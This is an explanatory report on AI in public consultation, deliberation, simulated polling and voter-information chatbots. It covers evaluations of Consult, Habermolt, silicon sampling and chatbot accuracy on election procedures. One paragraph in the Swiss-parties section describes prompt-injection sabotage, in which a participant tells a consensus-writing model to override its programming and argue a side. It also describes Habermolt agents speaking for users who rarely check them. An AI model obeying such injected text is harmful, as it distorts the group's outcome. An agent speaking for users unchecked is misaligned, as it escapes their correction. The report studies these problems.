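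Before people reviewed its list, the department's tool also found only about 75% of the themes that researchers had identified. The department therefore asks staff to read a random sample of responses and look for missing themes. It considers checking individual labels optional.

### Rare themes in the Consult evaluation

The Incubator also checked whether reviewers' corrections changed which themes in the benefits consultation were most common. Themes moved half a place in the ranking on average and never more than three places. But this check excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. For a question with 5,000 answers, the check could have left out a point that 249 people made.

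The corrections suggest that Consult tends to omit things. Reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, although the Incubator puts this down to reviewers being more inclined to include themes. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of answers (about 3,200) as containing a point that was not on the list of themes. Consult had no "none of the above" option, so without a reviewer nobody would know that those points were missing.

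Consult scored almost the same for people who reported a disability (0.819) as for those who did not (0.815). This suggests little bias between the two groups, but a tool can treat both equally and still miss unusual arguments from each.

Its results were much weaker at first on answers that came through a campaign website, scoring 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. In the second phase its score rose to 0.86. Policy experts gave feedback on the themes between phases of the main consultation, and a similar revision here might explain the rise, which would mean that the quality of the list of themes matters at least as much as the quality of the model.

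The Incubator decided that the results justified using Consult on the full consultation. The tool was also used for the Independent Water Commission, whose review informed the government's decision to abolish the water regulator Ofwat. *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses to the commission in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. At 19 seconds per response, 22 hours is enough to check about 4,200 responses, or 8% of the total. That is enough to judge how well Consult handles common themes, but a theme that appeared in 50 responses would turn up only about four times in the checked sample.

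### What officials do without AI

AI summaries should be compared with what officials would otherwise do, which is often to read a sample of the responses. The Department for Transport says that researchers typically draw up their list of themes from part of the responses, and it recommends reading 100 to 200. If 1% of respondents make a particular point, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing it, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, 500 people would have made that point, and an AI tool would at least process all of their responses.

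Careful readers also disagree. In the benefits consultation, pairs of reviewers gave identical labels to only 65% of answers, even though both had started from the same suggestions. No tool could match both reviewers on the other 35%, so some of Consult's apparent errors are differences of judgement.

Officials may read every response and still not take the responses seriously, and better summaries would do little to change that. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined three governments' consultations about AI policy and argues that policymakers were not really listening to citizens.

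AI can cover more responses than sampling does, but its mistakes may be more uniform. Among 125 reviewers, some will probably notice what others miss, but a model that misreads a dialect or an unfamiliar kind of argument is likely to do so throughout the consultation.

### What machine summaries lose

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries represent individual people's opinions. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans about policy and technology, with a separate group of 300 for each of ten questions, and five language models summarised subsets of their opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymaking. The researchers trained a scoring model on these ratings and used it to evaluate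 18 language models. The summaries systematically under-represented minority positions, and the order in which a model received the opinions also biased its summaries.

The scoring model is the weak point because its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single summary's score. The best general-purpose language model was a far worse judge, with a correlation of about 0.20, so officials should be wary of asking one chatbot to check another's summary.

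A summary can also report accurately who supports a proposal but give an arbitrary account of why. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four language models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, the models misjudged whether the writer supported the rule in only 4% to 7% of cases. But when the models named each comment's main argument in their own words, one produced 137 different themes on average and another 237. Any two models shared about 3% of their labels, compared with 13% when the same model received reworded instructions. Najera and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement comes from different wording for the same idea.

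They then gave the models a fixed list of 17 themes, and the deepest disagreements disappeared. They thought the list had suppressed the disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that made several arguments still had to go under one heading. Consult reduces this problem by allowing several themes per answer, but it still depends on a fixed list, so the officials who approve the themes influence the summary more than anyone who checks the labels later.

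Losing an uncommon argument matters most when a consultation is meant to gather reasons. US agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and one engineer who spots a safety defect may be more useful than 1,000 people who say they dislike the rule. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of whether AI could write realistic comments, also analysed real ones and found that industry mostly wrote about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety. A summary that left out the unions' comments could therefore lose most of the safety arguments.

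Officials could test for this cheaply by adding 20 invented responses with the same unusual argument to a copy of the data and checking whether the summary includes it. Repeating the test with 50 and 100 responses would show roughly how many people must make a point before the system reports it.

### A guarantee for smaller groups

Another approach is to choose statements by a rule that protects smaller groups. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) look for a short list of statements in which every large enough group has one it supports. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, so any 20 who agree on something have a claim to a statement that reflects it.

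Picking the most popular statements can leave a minority unrepresented. If 80 people want to close a street and all approve the same five statements in favour, a five-statement summary would include nothing from the 20 opponents.

The basic condition, called justified representation, requires only that if at least 20 people all support the same statement, at least one of them supports something on the list. Since this applies to any 20 such people, at most 19 people who support the same statement can be left with nothing on the list that they support. In a group of 40, at least 21 must support something on the list.

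Justified representation does not make the list proportional. One statement for closure and four against would satisfy it, although supporters outnumber opponents by four to one. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a follow-up paper, warns that even equal space for a large and a small group can be highly misleading. Fish and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, balanced justified representation, which assigns 20 people to each statement. The list fails if 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but each rate their assigned statement below it. In the street example, the supporters would get four statements and the opponents one.

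Software can aim for a similar result by using only statements that participants wrote and voted on. One method that Grossi describes gives a list 1 point for the first statement a person supports, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, then adds up the points for everyone. In the street example, the possible lists score as follows:

- five statements for closure: 80 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 183
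- four for and one against: 80 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) + 20 × 1 ≈ 187
- three for and two against: 80 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 20 × (1 + 1/2) ≈ 177

The split of four to one wins, and lists with more statements against closure score lower still.

Fish and colleagues want to consider any statement that could be written, including compromises that no participant thought of. Like the designers of the Habermas Machine, they therefore use AI to write new statements and to predict how strongly each person would support them. In a trial with 100 participants, the process found a statement that 20 people would rate highly, assigned them to it, and repeated the search with the remaining 80, until it had condensed the group's opinions into five statements.

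*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. But the mathematical guarantee depends on the model's predictions being right. Suppose 20 tenants all want a cap on rents. The model processes their complaints and wrongly predicts that five of them would be happy with "Build more homes", which is already on the list. Only 15 tenants now appear to lack a statement they support, which is too few to earn a place on the list, so the process leaves out the rent cap. The list passes according to the predictions, even though none of the 20 tenants supports anything on it.

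Fish and colleagues also asked participants to rate the finished statements. In the tenants' case, ratings would show that "Build more homes" has less support than the model predicted, but not how many people want a rent cap, because no statement on the list proposes one. An organiser could find out by letting participants add their own statements and vote on them, as Polis does.

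## Can AI stand-ins speak, vote or answer polls for citizens?

AI mediators and summaries still require citizens to write an opinion, vote on statements or answer a consultation. An AI stand-in would do this for them. Current stand-ins reproduce the typical view of a kind of person fairly well, but are much less reliable at predicting what a particular person thinks.

How much a stand-in's errors matter depends partly on whether anyone can correct them. An absent person represented by an AI can read what it wrote and object. A simulated respondent might answer as a 45-year-old tenant with a degree and left-wing views. Even if those details came from a real person, that person never sees the answers, so nobody can object that the answers misrepresent their views.

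### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where AI representatives debate on behalf of their users. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 debates, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Its developers describe the process in *Habermolt*:

1. The agent interviews the user.
2. It writes down whatever it judges worth keeping in a free-text memory, which it uses in every later debate.
3. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates, joins those where it considers its memory sufficient, and writes an opinion without asking the user. A user can also send it to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews the user about that topic.
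4. The agent ranks candidate statements that other agents have written, and can add one of its own. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks the winner.
5. The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or the agent's own statement at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows the action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent the user.

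The agent therefore decides what to remember, when to speak and what to say. If a new statement arrives after an agent has ranked four others, the platform itself ranks the new one third of five until the agent next runs. The developers call the middle position an unbiased starting point, but the ranking then includes a preference that neither the user nor the agent has formed.

### Similar opinions from different users

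If agents' memories let them represent their users' views in a debate, the agents' opinions should differ roughly as much as the users do. The developers measured the similarity of opinions within each debate, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote autonomously had a mean similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of the agents had a substantial memory.

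A likely explanation is that the model fills gaps in the memory with its own default view. For example, a memory might record that a user rents a flat and dislikes traffic, which does not indicate the user's position in a debate about AI research. Every agent then has to generate a position without guidance, and similar models generate similar ones. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747). Longer memories did not help either.

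This evidence is only suggestive. The interview figure comes from just 33 opinions, compared with 766 autonomous ones, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really do agree. A better test would ask users to write their own opinion before seeing the agent's, and then compare the two.

The evidence about the winning statements is weaker still. The developers compared ten ways of producing a statement, across ten debates, with two language models as judges. Habermolt's method did best at representing the agents' views, but its statements were vague. The judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed sharply about whether those statements represented the agents.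 One judge rated them above a plain AI summary in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the other did so in 87%.

### Corrections that users rarely make

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only eight revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or they may not have checked them. Checking about 15 opinions per agent takes some effort, and more active agents take more effort to check.

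Correcting an agent's memory also affects only the opinions it gives afterwards. If the agent has already said in twelve debates that its user supports rent control, the user has to find and change those twelve opinions one by one. The platform cannot tell whether a user who edits an opinion is correcting a mistake or has changed their mind.

An AI representative that nobody checks is in practice close to a simulated respondent with a real person's name attached. Habermolt could require users to approve each opinion their agent gives before it counts. Approving a paragraph is quicker than writing one, but it would still take some of the attention the agents are supposed to save.

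### Judging a representative by the result

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose judging how well an AI represents someone by the decision the group reaches. A "digital representative" can use different words from the absent person, as long as the decision is as good for the group's members as it would have been had that person taken part.

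Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI models could stand in for citizens, using data from 2,290 people who had used the Habermas Machine. The models replaced participants only to critique the draft statement. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The critique from the larger of two specially trained models included the same point, while the critique from the same model without the training questioned whether the tax should exist at all. When critiques from the trained models replaced the real ones, participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all.

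Another model predicted this agreement, and no participant judged the result. Outcomes are also a lenient test of any one representative. If a motion passes by 550 votes to 450, an agent could vote against its user's wishes without changing the result. Similarly, Jarrett and colleagues found that replacing a single critique made fairly little difference to the final statement, probably because the mediator disregards critiques that are out of line with the rest. An agent could therefore pass this test while misrepresenting someone whose views the group would have ignored anyway. Jarrett and colleagues agree that the firmest test is whether people endorse their representatives, and they present the agents as a tool for simulation, not as substitutes for accountable people.

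### People's views of their representatives

For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) recruited 746 participants to match the US population and had each try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

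Participants preferred speaking for themselves (an average rating of 7.6 out of 10) to having an AI representative (6.9), and liked submitting views to a single system least (6.1). They found being represented about as fair as taking part, and generally agreed that their agent had described their opinions accurately. This is the best evidence so far for AI representatives.

The study has limits, though. The paper's summary states that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation. That fits one of the questionnaires, but on the ten-point rating they closed only about half the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). "Direct participation" also meant arguing with four machines. When the researchers asked about a discussion with other people instead, opinion was evenly split. Deliberation is also supposed to let people change their minds, and being represented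 by an agent weakened that effect only slightly. Participants' own budgets shifted by 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 when they spoke for themselves.

A separate experiment ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people. Agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures, or if they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. If citizens brought their own agents to a real debate, those who paid for a better model or knew how to instruct it would have more influence than others. An organiser could give everyone the same model and a word limit, but a common model would probably make the agents' opinions more alike.

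### Augmented democracy

Other researchers want agents to help citizens vote on individual policies. César Hidalgo proposed this in 2018 under the name "augmented democracy". In an election, a voter who likes one party's tax policy and another's health policy has to choose one party's whole platform. A personal agent could predict the voter's choice on each policy separately, and could cover far more policies than anyone has time to study.

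Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested AI stand-ins for citizens in 2024, in a study that became the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers. Each training example gave a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, along with the choice that person had made. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same personal details.

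The most accurate model, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, correctly predicted which of two proposals a person would pick 76.7% of the time, and several others were right about 70% of the time. The main benchmark was a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing people always pick Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule could make no prediction, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time. BERT, an older and smaller language model, did no better than chance.

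These baselines are fairly easy to beat. A stronger one would have been to always choose the proposal that was more popular in the training half. At 76.7% accuracy, an agent that cast 20 votes would get about five wrong. All six models predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives', and graduates' better than non-graduates'. Some models often changed their answer when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

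A more basic difficulty is that the models in this test had no data on a person's previous choices, so two people with identical descriptions would get identical predictions. That makes the agents more like simulated respondents than personal representatives.

The results were better for the group as a whole. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding predictions for about a fifth of the others raised this to roughly 75%. The benefit shrank as the real sample grew, which suggests that such predictions are most useful for supplementing a very small survey. But the study tested these estimates only against the 267 volunteers, who included more liberals than conservatives, so it does not show that the method would work for Brazil.

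### AI versions of Swiss parties

The second chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis turns from citizens to parties. The researchers built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from their votes and speeches between 2003 and 2023. For proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, an AI mediator drafted a statement for each party and revised it over five rounds of feedback from the agents. The researchers then checked whether each statement represented more of the party's internal factions than the party's official press release did. They used the agents' ratings and, as a further check, a model's ratings based on the lawmakers' speeches about each proposal.

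| Party | AI statement covered more factions (agents' ratings) | AI statement covered more factions (speech-based ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 proposals | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

The AI statements did best for parties of the left and centre, though the Liberals' good result depended heavily on who judged it. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, so the agents probably represent lawmakers from some parties much better than those from others. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may be more varied, or that right-wing politicians more often describe the world than demand a specific change. He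 does not rule out bias in the models' training data.

No actual lawmaker rated any of these texts. Press releases are meant to persuade voters and present a united party, so covering fewer factions is not necessarily a failure. The agents could not vote, and each one's position started from how the lawmaker had voted. That is a sensible precaution, but it means a politician has to decide first.

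The last chapter covers sabotage of AI-written consensus statements. A participant asked for an opinion on Scottish independence might instead submit an instruction telling the model to override its programming and explain why leaving the UK is a good idea. Ordinary language models were widely vulnerable to such attacks, especially when the group was almost evenly divided. A combination of defences reduced the problem substantially. The risk would grow if agents acted alone, because a malicious user could have one submit such text to every debate it joined.

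### Silicon sampling

Language models could simulate respondents so that opinion polls can be run without interviewing people. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" for this method in 2023. They gave the language model GPT-3 the characteristics of real participants in a long-running American election survey, told it to answer as each person, and compared its answers with the real ones. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports correlations between 0.90 and 0.94.

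Predicting how people vote is a fairly easy test for a model if the description it is given of them includes their party and ideology. Predicting what they think about a new bus lane would be harder.

AI stand-ins are attractive because a model can answer within minutes, at little cost, on behalf of people whom pollsters struggle to reach. It can also answer any number of times. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) describes generating 60 responses for each of 9,249 real people, or 554,940 in all. The extra responses reduce only the random variation in the model's output, and do not correct any errors it makes about a group such as tenants.

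### Correct averages and wrong individuals

Suppose that five tenants of the same age, education and politics rate a plan to close their street to cars, and that a model answers for each of them:

| | Tenant 1 | Tenant 2 | Tenant 3 | Tenant 4 | Tenant 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating out of 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Simulated rating | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The simulated average is exactly right, but every individual rating is wrong, by a mean of 3.6 points. A council that saw only the simulation would think tenants were lukewarm about the plan, when three strongly oppose it and two strongly support it.

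Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a milder version of this in real data. They used two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to simulate each of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The models' answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with the same profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. The correlations between the models' answers and those of the actual person were lower, at 0.28 and 0.26.

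A perfect score was impossible because people with the same profile disagree, and no prediction based on a profile can account for what the profile leaves out. Even the researchers' own statistical estimate of the typical answer had a correlation of only 0.44 with individuals' answers, and the models fell well short of that.

The models also exaggerated how well personal characteristics predict people's answers. These characteristics accounted for 19% of the variation in real answers. In the simulated answers, they produced variation equal to 62% (Gemini) or 47% (GPT-5-mini) of the total variation in real answers. Asking a model the same question again restored little of the missing variation among people with the same profile. A simulated public can therefore make groups look further apart than they are and hide disagreements within each group.

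Checking each question separately may not reveal the problem. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of answers to 100 questions from two American surveys. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated one. They took the distance that 95% of respondents fell within, and divided it by the equivalent distance between real people:

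coverage gap = distance from real to simulated respondents / distance between real respondents

A score of 1 means the simulation covers the public as well as another real sample would. The six main models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the real totals did better, at 1.16 and 1.25, even though it could give the same respondent contradictory answers, such as devout in one and atheist in the next.

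The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the crude program had the real survey totals and they did not. Kumagae and Kaneko also ran their main tests mostly on small models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Some larger models and other settings came close to the crude program or beat it. None did as well as a statistical model that also considered how answers to different questions were correlated.

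### Subgroups and wording

Accuracy also varies between groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study from Singapore in which simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44. Reporting only the overall figure can hide such differences. For example, a model that is right about 90% of a majority of 800 people and 60% of a minority of 200 has an overall accuracy of 84%.

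Small changes to a question can alter the result too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers depend on how the options are ordered and labelled. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that simulated answers varied too little between respondents and changed depending on how the prompt was worded and when it was asked. Human respondents are also sensitive to wording, so the problem is partly familiar. But a ministry that used simulations to track public opinion over several months could mistake the effect of a software update for a real shift. And because each run costs so little, anyone who wanted a particular answer could try 20 versions of the question and publish the most convenient result.

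### Where simulation has worked

Simulated respondents have done well in some commercial tests. Suchecki and Florès describe a 2025 study by Maier and colleagues, which covered 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The models responded in free text, which software converted into ratings by comparing it with reference sentences. The method reproduced how the products ranked for purchase intent, reaching about 90% of the consistency that people show when they answer the same survey twice, and the spread of ratings was realistic. A company could reasonably use this method to choose which products to develop. It is less clear that it would work for disputed public policies, where a council needs to know who objects and why.

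Richer information about individuals might make AI stand-ins more accurate. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* cites agents built from two-hour interviews that reached 85% "normalized accuracy" on a major American survey, meaning they matched people's answers 85% as often as people repeated their own earlier answers. If people repeat themselves 80% of the time, the agents would be right 68% of the time. Yet Suchecki and Florès also cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, in which the answers of agents built from detailed personal data had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they represented.

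The two results may conflict less than they seem to. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" will be right 80% of the time without identifying a single person who disagrees. Such a model would score well on accuracy but not on correlation.

Suchecki and Florès conclude that simulated respondents are suitable for testing questionnaires, exploring ideas and comparing broad groups, but not as substitutes for individuals. Testing a questionnaire is particularly safe. If a simulation suggests that a consultation question is confusing, officials can rewrite it before real people answer, and their answers will show whether the change worked.

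### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Some governments may want to simulate how a community would react to a policy. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, set three conditions for doing so. Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, should not simulate people without their participation, and should not use simulations unless identifiable people are accountable for them.

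Forecasts based on simulated residents are hard to check. If a government rejects a policy because simulated residents responded badly, nobody will learn how the real residents would have responded. Historical data is a poor check when past discrimination shaped it. Luo and colleagues also worry that a doubtful result may become the official baseline for judging later models. Even an accurate simulation can do harm. A model of how immigrants respond to public services could help a government improve those services, but it could also help the government find the most effective way to drive immigrants out.

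Their conditions are that members of the community should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should have a formal way to contest the results. The official record should also show who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice. The body that commissioned it should not control its validation, which would make it harder to try different wordings until one gives the desired result.

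Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any difference between a model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. The people who volunteer to describe a community may not be typical of it, and they can be wrong about how they would behave. The participation rule also removes much of the saving from simulation, because an agency that follows it has already found the people it wanted to simulate and could ask them about the policy directly. It could then use simulation only for work that a survey cannot do, such as comparing hundreds of evacuation plans for a large public event.

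## What happens when voters ask a chatbot how, or for whom, to vote?

Unlike people who send an AI representative, voters who consult a chatbot still cast their own votes, but they delegate finding out how to vote or deciding whom to vote for. In 2026 the leading chatbots answered most questions about American voting procedures correctly, but in two large tests about one answer in eight was outdated or wrong. Most chatbots will also give advice about candidates to a user who asks twice. This advice is harder to judge because there is no official answer to check it against.

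Voters now commonly ask chatbots both how to vote and for whom. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, reports that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to take voting advice from a chatbot before the October 2025 parliamentary election.

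### Answers about voting procedure

Questions about voting deadlines and identification rules have official answers, so researchers can check a chatbot's replies against them. The most detailed attempt is by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 they asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 of the questions were typical of what an ordinary voter might ask, and five contained a false or misleading claim.

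For the ordinary questions, the researchers first wrote full reference answers from official sources. A language model compared each reply with the reference and listed possible faults, and a team of seven analysts then gave the reply one of four codes. The English answers divided as follows:

- accurate, specific and complete: 71%;
- correct at its core, but missing something that could trip up a voter, such as a required step: 16%;
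- outdated, for example with a deadline from an earlier election: 6%;
- inaccurate in some other way: 6%.

The report treats the last two groups, 12% of answers, as those that could seriously mislead a voter. But by its own definition, an incomplete answer can also lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so the share of risky answers is between 12% and 29%.

Errors coded the same way can have very different consequences. In Pennsylvania, all six models stated in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot because of a missing or wrong date on the envelope, although a court had ended that rule in 2025. A voter who believed this would date the envelope carefully and lose nothing. In Arizona, five of the six stated that voters had five business days after the election to fix a signature problem, when the 2026 rule allowed five calendar days. After an election on Tuesday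 3 November, a voter who trusted the chatbot could arrive the following Tuesday, two days too late.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers in English 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 84% of the time, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Every model did worse in Spanish, and the share of accurate and complete answers across all six fell from 71% to 55%. Most of that drop came from answers that left out information. Only 42% of the Spanish answers to "Can I vote by mail?" were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

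Broad questions also produced more omissions. Utah asks for four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if they verify the signature. When the researchers asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Voters who don't know about the digits are unlikely to ask about them directly, but only nine of 36 answers to other questions about mail voting mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the fallback.

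De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, so the results probably overstate the national error rate. They also asked each question only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time.

### Old conspiracy theories and new rumours

The chatbots did much better with the misleading questions. They refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in 1% or 2%. Another language model coded these answers, and analysts checked a 5% sample.

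Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, put chatbots under more pressure by posing as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories and pushing back when a chatbot disagreed. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said that every chatbot disputed every theory. He had expected them to give in and flatter the user.

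Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that 32.5% of the chatbots' answers contained at least one factual error and 34.7% had a problem with their citations. Norden says the study did not test practical questions about how to vote, so the first figure does not mean that a third of voters would get a wrong deadline. Longer answers are also more likely to be counted as wrong, because a single error is enough. If an answer makes ten factual claims and each has a 4% chance of being wrong, the answer has about a 34% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.96^10). Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so the chatbots did not cause all of the citation problems.

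Familiar theories are also the easiest to refute, because journalists and officials have already debunked them. In late October 2026, a video clip containing a fabricated accusation against a Texas Senate candidate began to circulate. AFP reports that Google's AI Overviews and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the claim when the monitoring group NewsGuard asked about it. When AFP later ran its own test, fact-checkers had widely debunked the clip and the tools cited them, so voters who had asked earlier got worse answers.

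### Why error rates range from zero to 40%

Other tests in 2026 produced very different figures. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that studies democracy, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports IFPG's results for October. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, tested eight. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers only the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search. In an earlier test by AI Democracy Projects (2024), more than 40 election officials, journalists and academics judged five models.

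| Test | Questions | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects, 2024 | Voting and elections | Experts judged the answer inaccurate | Over half |
| States United Democracy Center, early 2026 | Basic voter questions | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Procedure, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | Conspiracy theories | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
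| IFPG, October 2026 | Procedure | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, autumn 2026 | Elections in general | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and IFPG used similar questions and counted similar errors in their tests, and their results were close. IFPG judged that 5.9% of answers about procedure had errors serious enough to mislead a voter. The finding of no errors comes from 402 answers about three states, and the same organisation had found errors in 7% to 8% of answers in its round the previous autumn. Even in the better round, the tools directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

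Chatbots have almost certainly improved since 2024, but the tests are too different to show by how much. Averages also hide large differences between products. In IFPG's test, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth.

Anthropic replied that IFPG had collected some answers through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG says it compared that route with the ordinary website and got similar results. Meta and Google made similar objections to the AI Democracy Projects' findings in 2024, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. Meta dismissed the findings as "meaningless" because the testers had used a developer model. The objection is reasonable, but Meta's Muse Spark, the only product that the Institute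 for Strategic Dialogue tested as consumers see it, had the lowest score of the six. Companies could settle the dispute by giving researchers a way to test their consumer products at scale.

### A chatbot that uses only official documents

One remedy is to restrict the sources a chatbot can use. Researchers at the University of Maryland have built a chatbot called VIOLETS (Voter Information from Official Local Election Trusted Sources). According to Scriber (2026), it uses vetted information from Maryland's State Board of Elections and the Montgomery County board, and the team must be able to trace every answer to a document or web page from one of the two boards. It refuses questions about candidates and their platforms.

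The team is comparing VIOLETS with a search engine that retrieves the same official information. One group of voters uses the chatbot and another uses the search engine. Both answer questions before and after about their political knowledge and their confidence in local elections. The experiment was still running on 28 October 2026, six days before the midterms, and the team had no results to report.

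Both groups have access to the same facts, so any difference between them should come from the conversation itself. That result would be useful to an election office deciding whether to add a chatbot to its website. The experiment will not show whether VIOLETS makes fewer mistakes than ChatGPT, which would require the kind of marking described above. The team wants to reassure voters that American elections are safe and well run, but a friendly chatbot might raise trust without teaching anyone anything, so a gain in knowledge would be better evidence that VIOLETS works than a gain in trust.

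Official documents can also be out of date. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for stale pages and old PDFs on their own sites, because chatbots read them too. Government sources made up 60% of the citations in answers to ordinary questions.

### Routing questions to chosen suppliers

AI companies have taken a similar approach on a larger scale by getting election data from specialist organisations. According to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*, OpenAI arranged for the Associated Press to provide live vote counts in the United States and Brazil, and for the non-profit Democracy Works to supply information on registration and polling places. Anthropic also works with Democracy Works, and in 2024 it announced a trial that would send users with election questions to the non-profit's TurboVote service.

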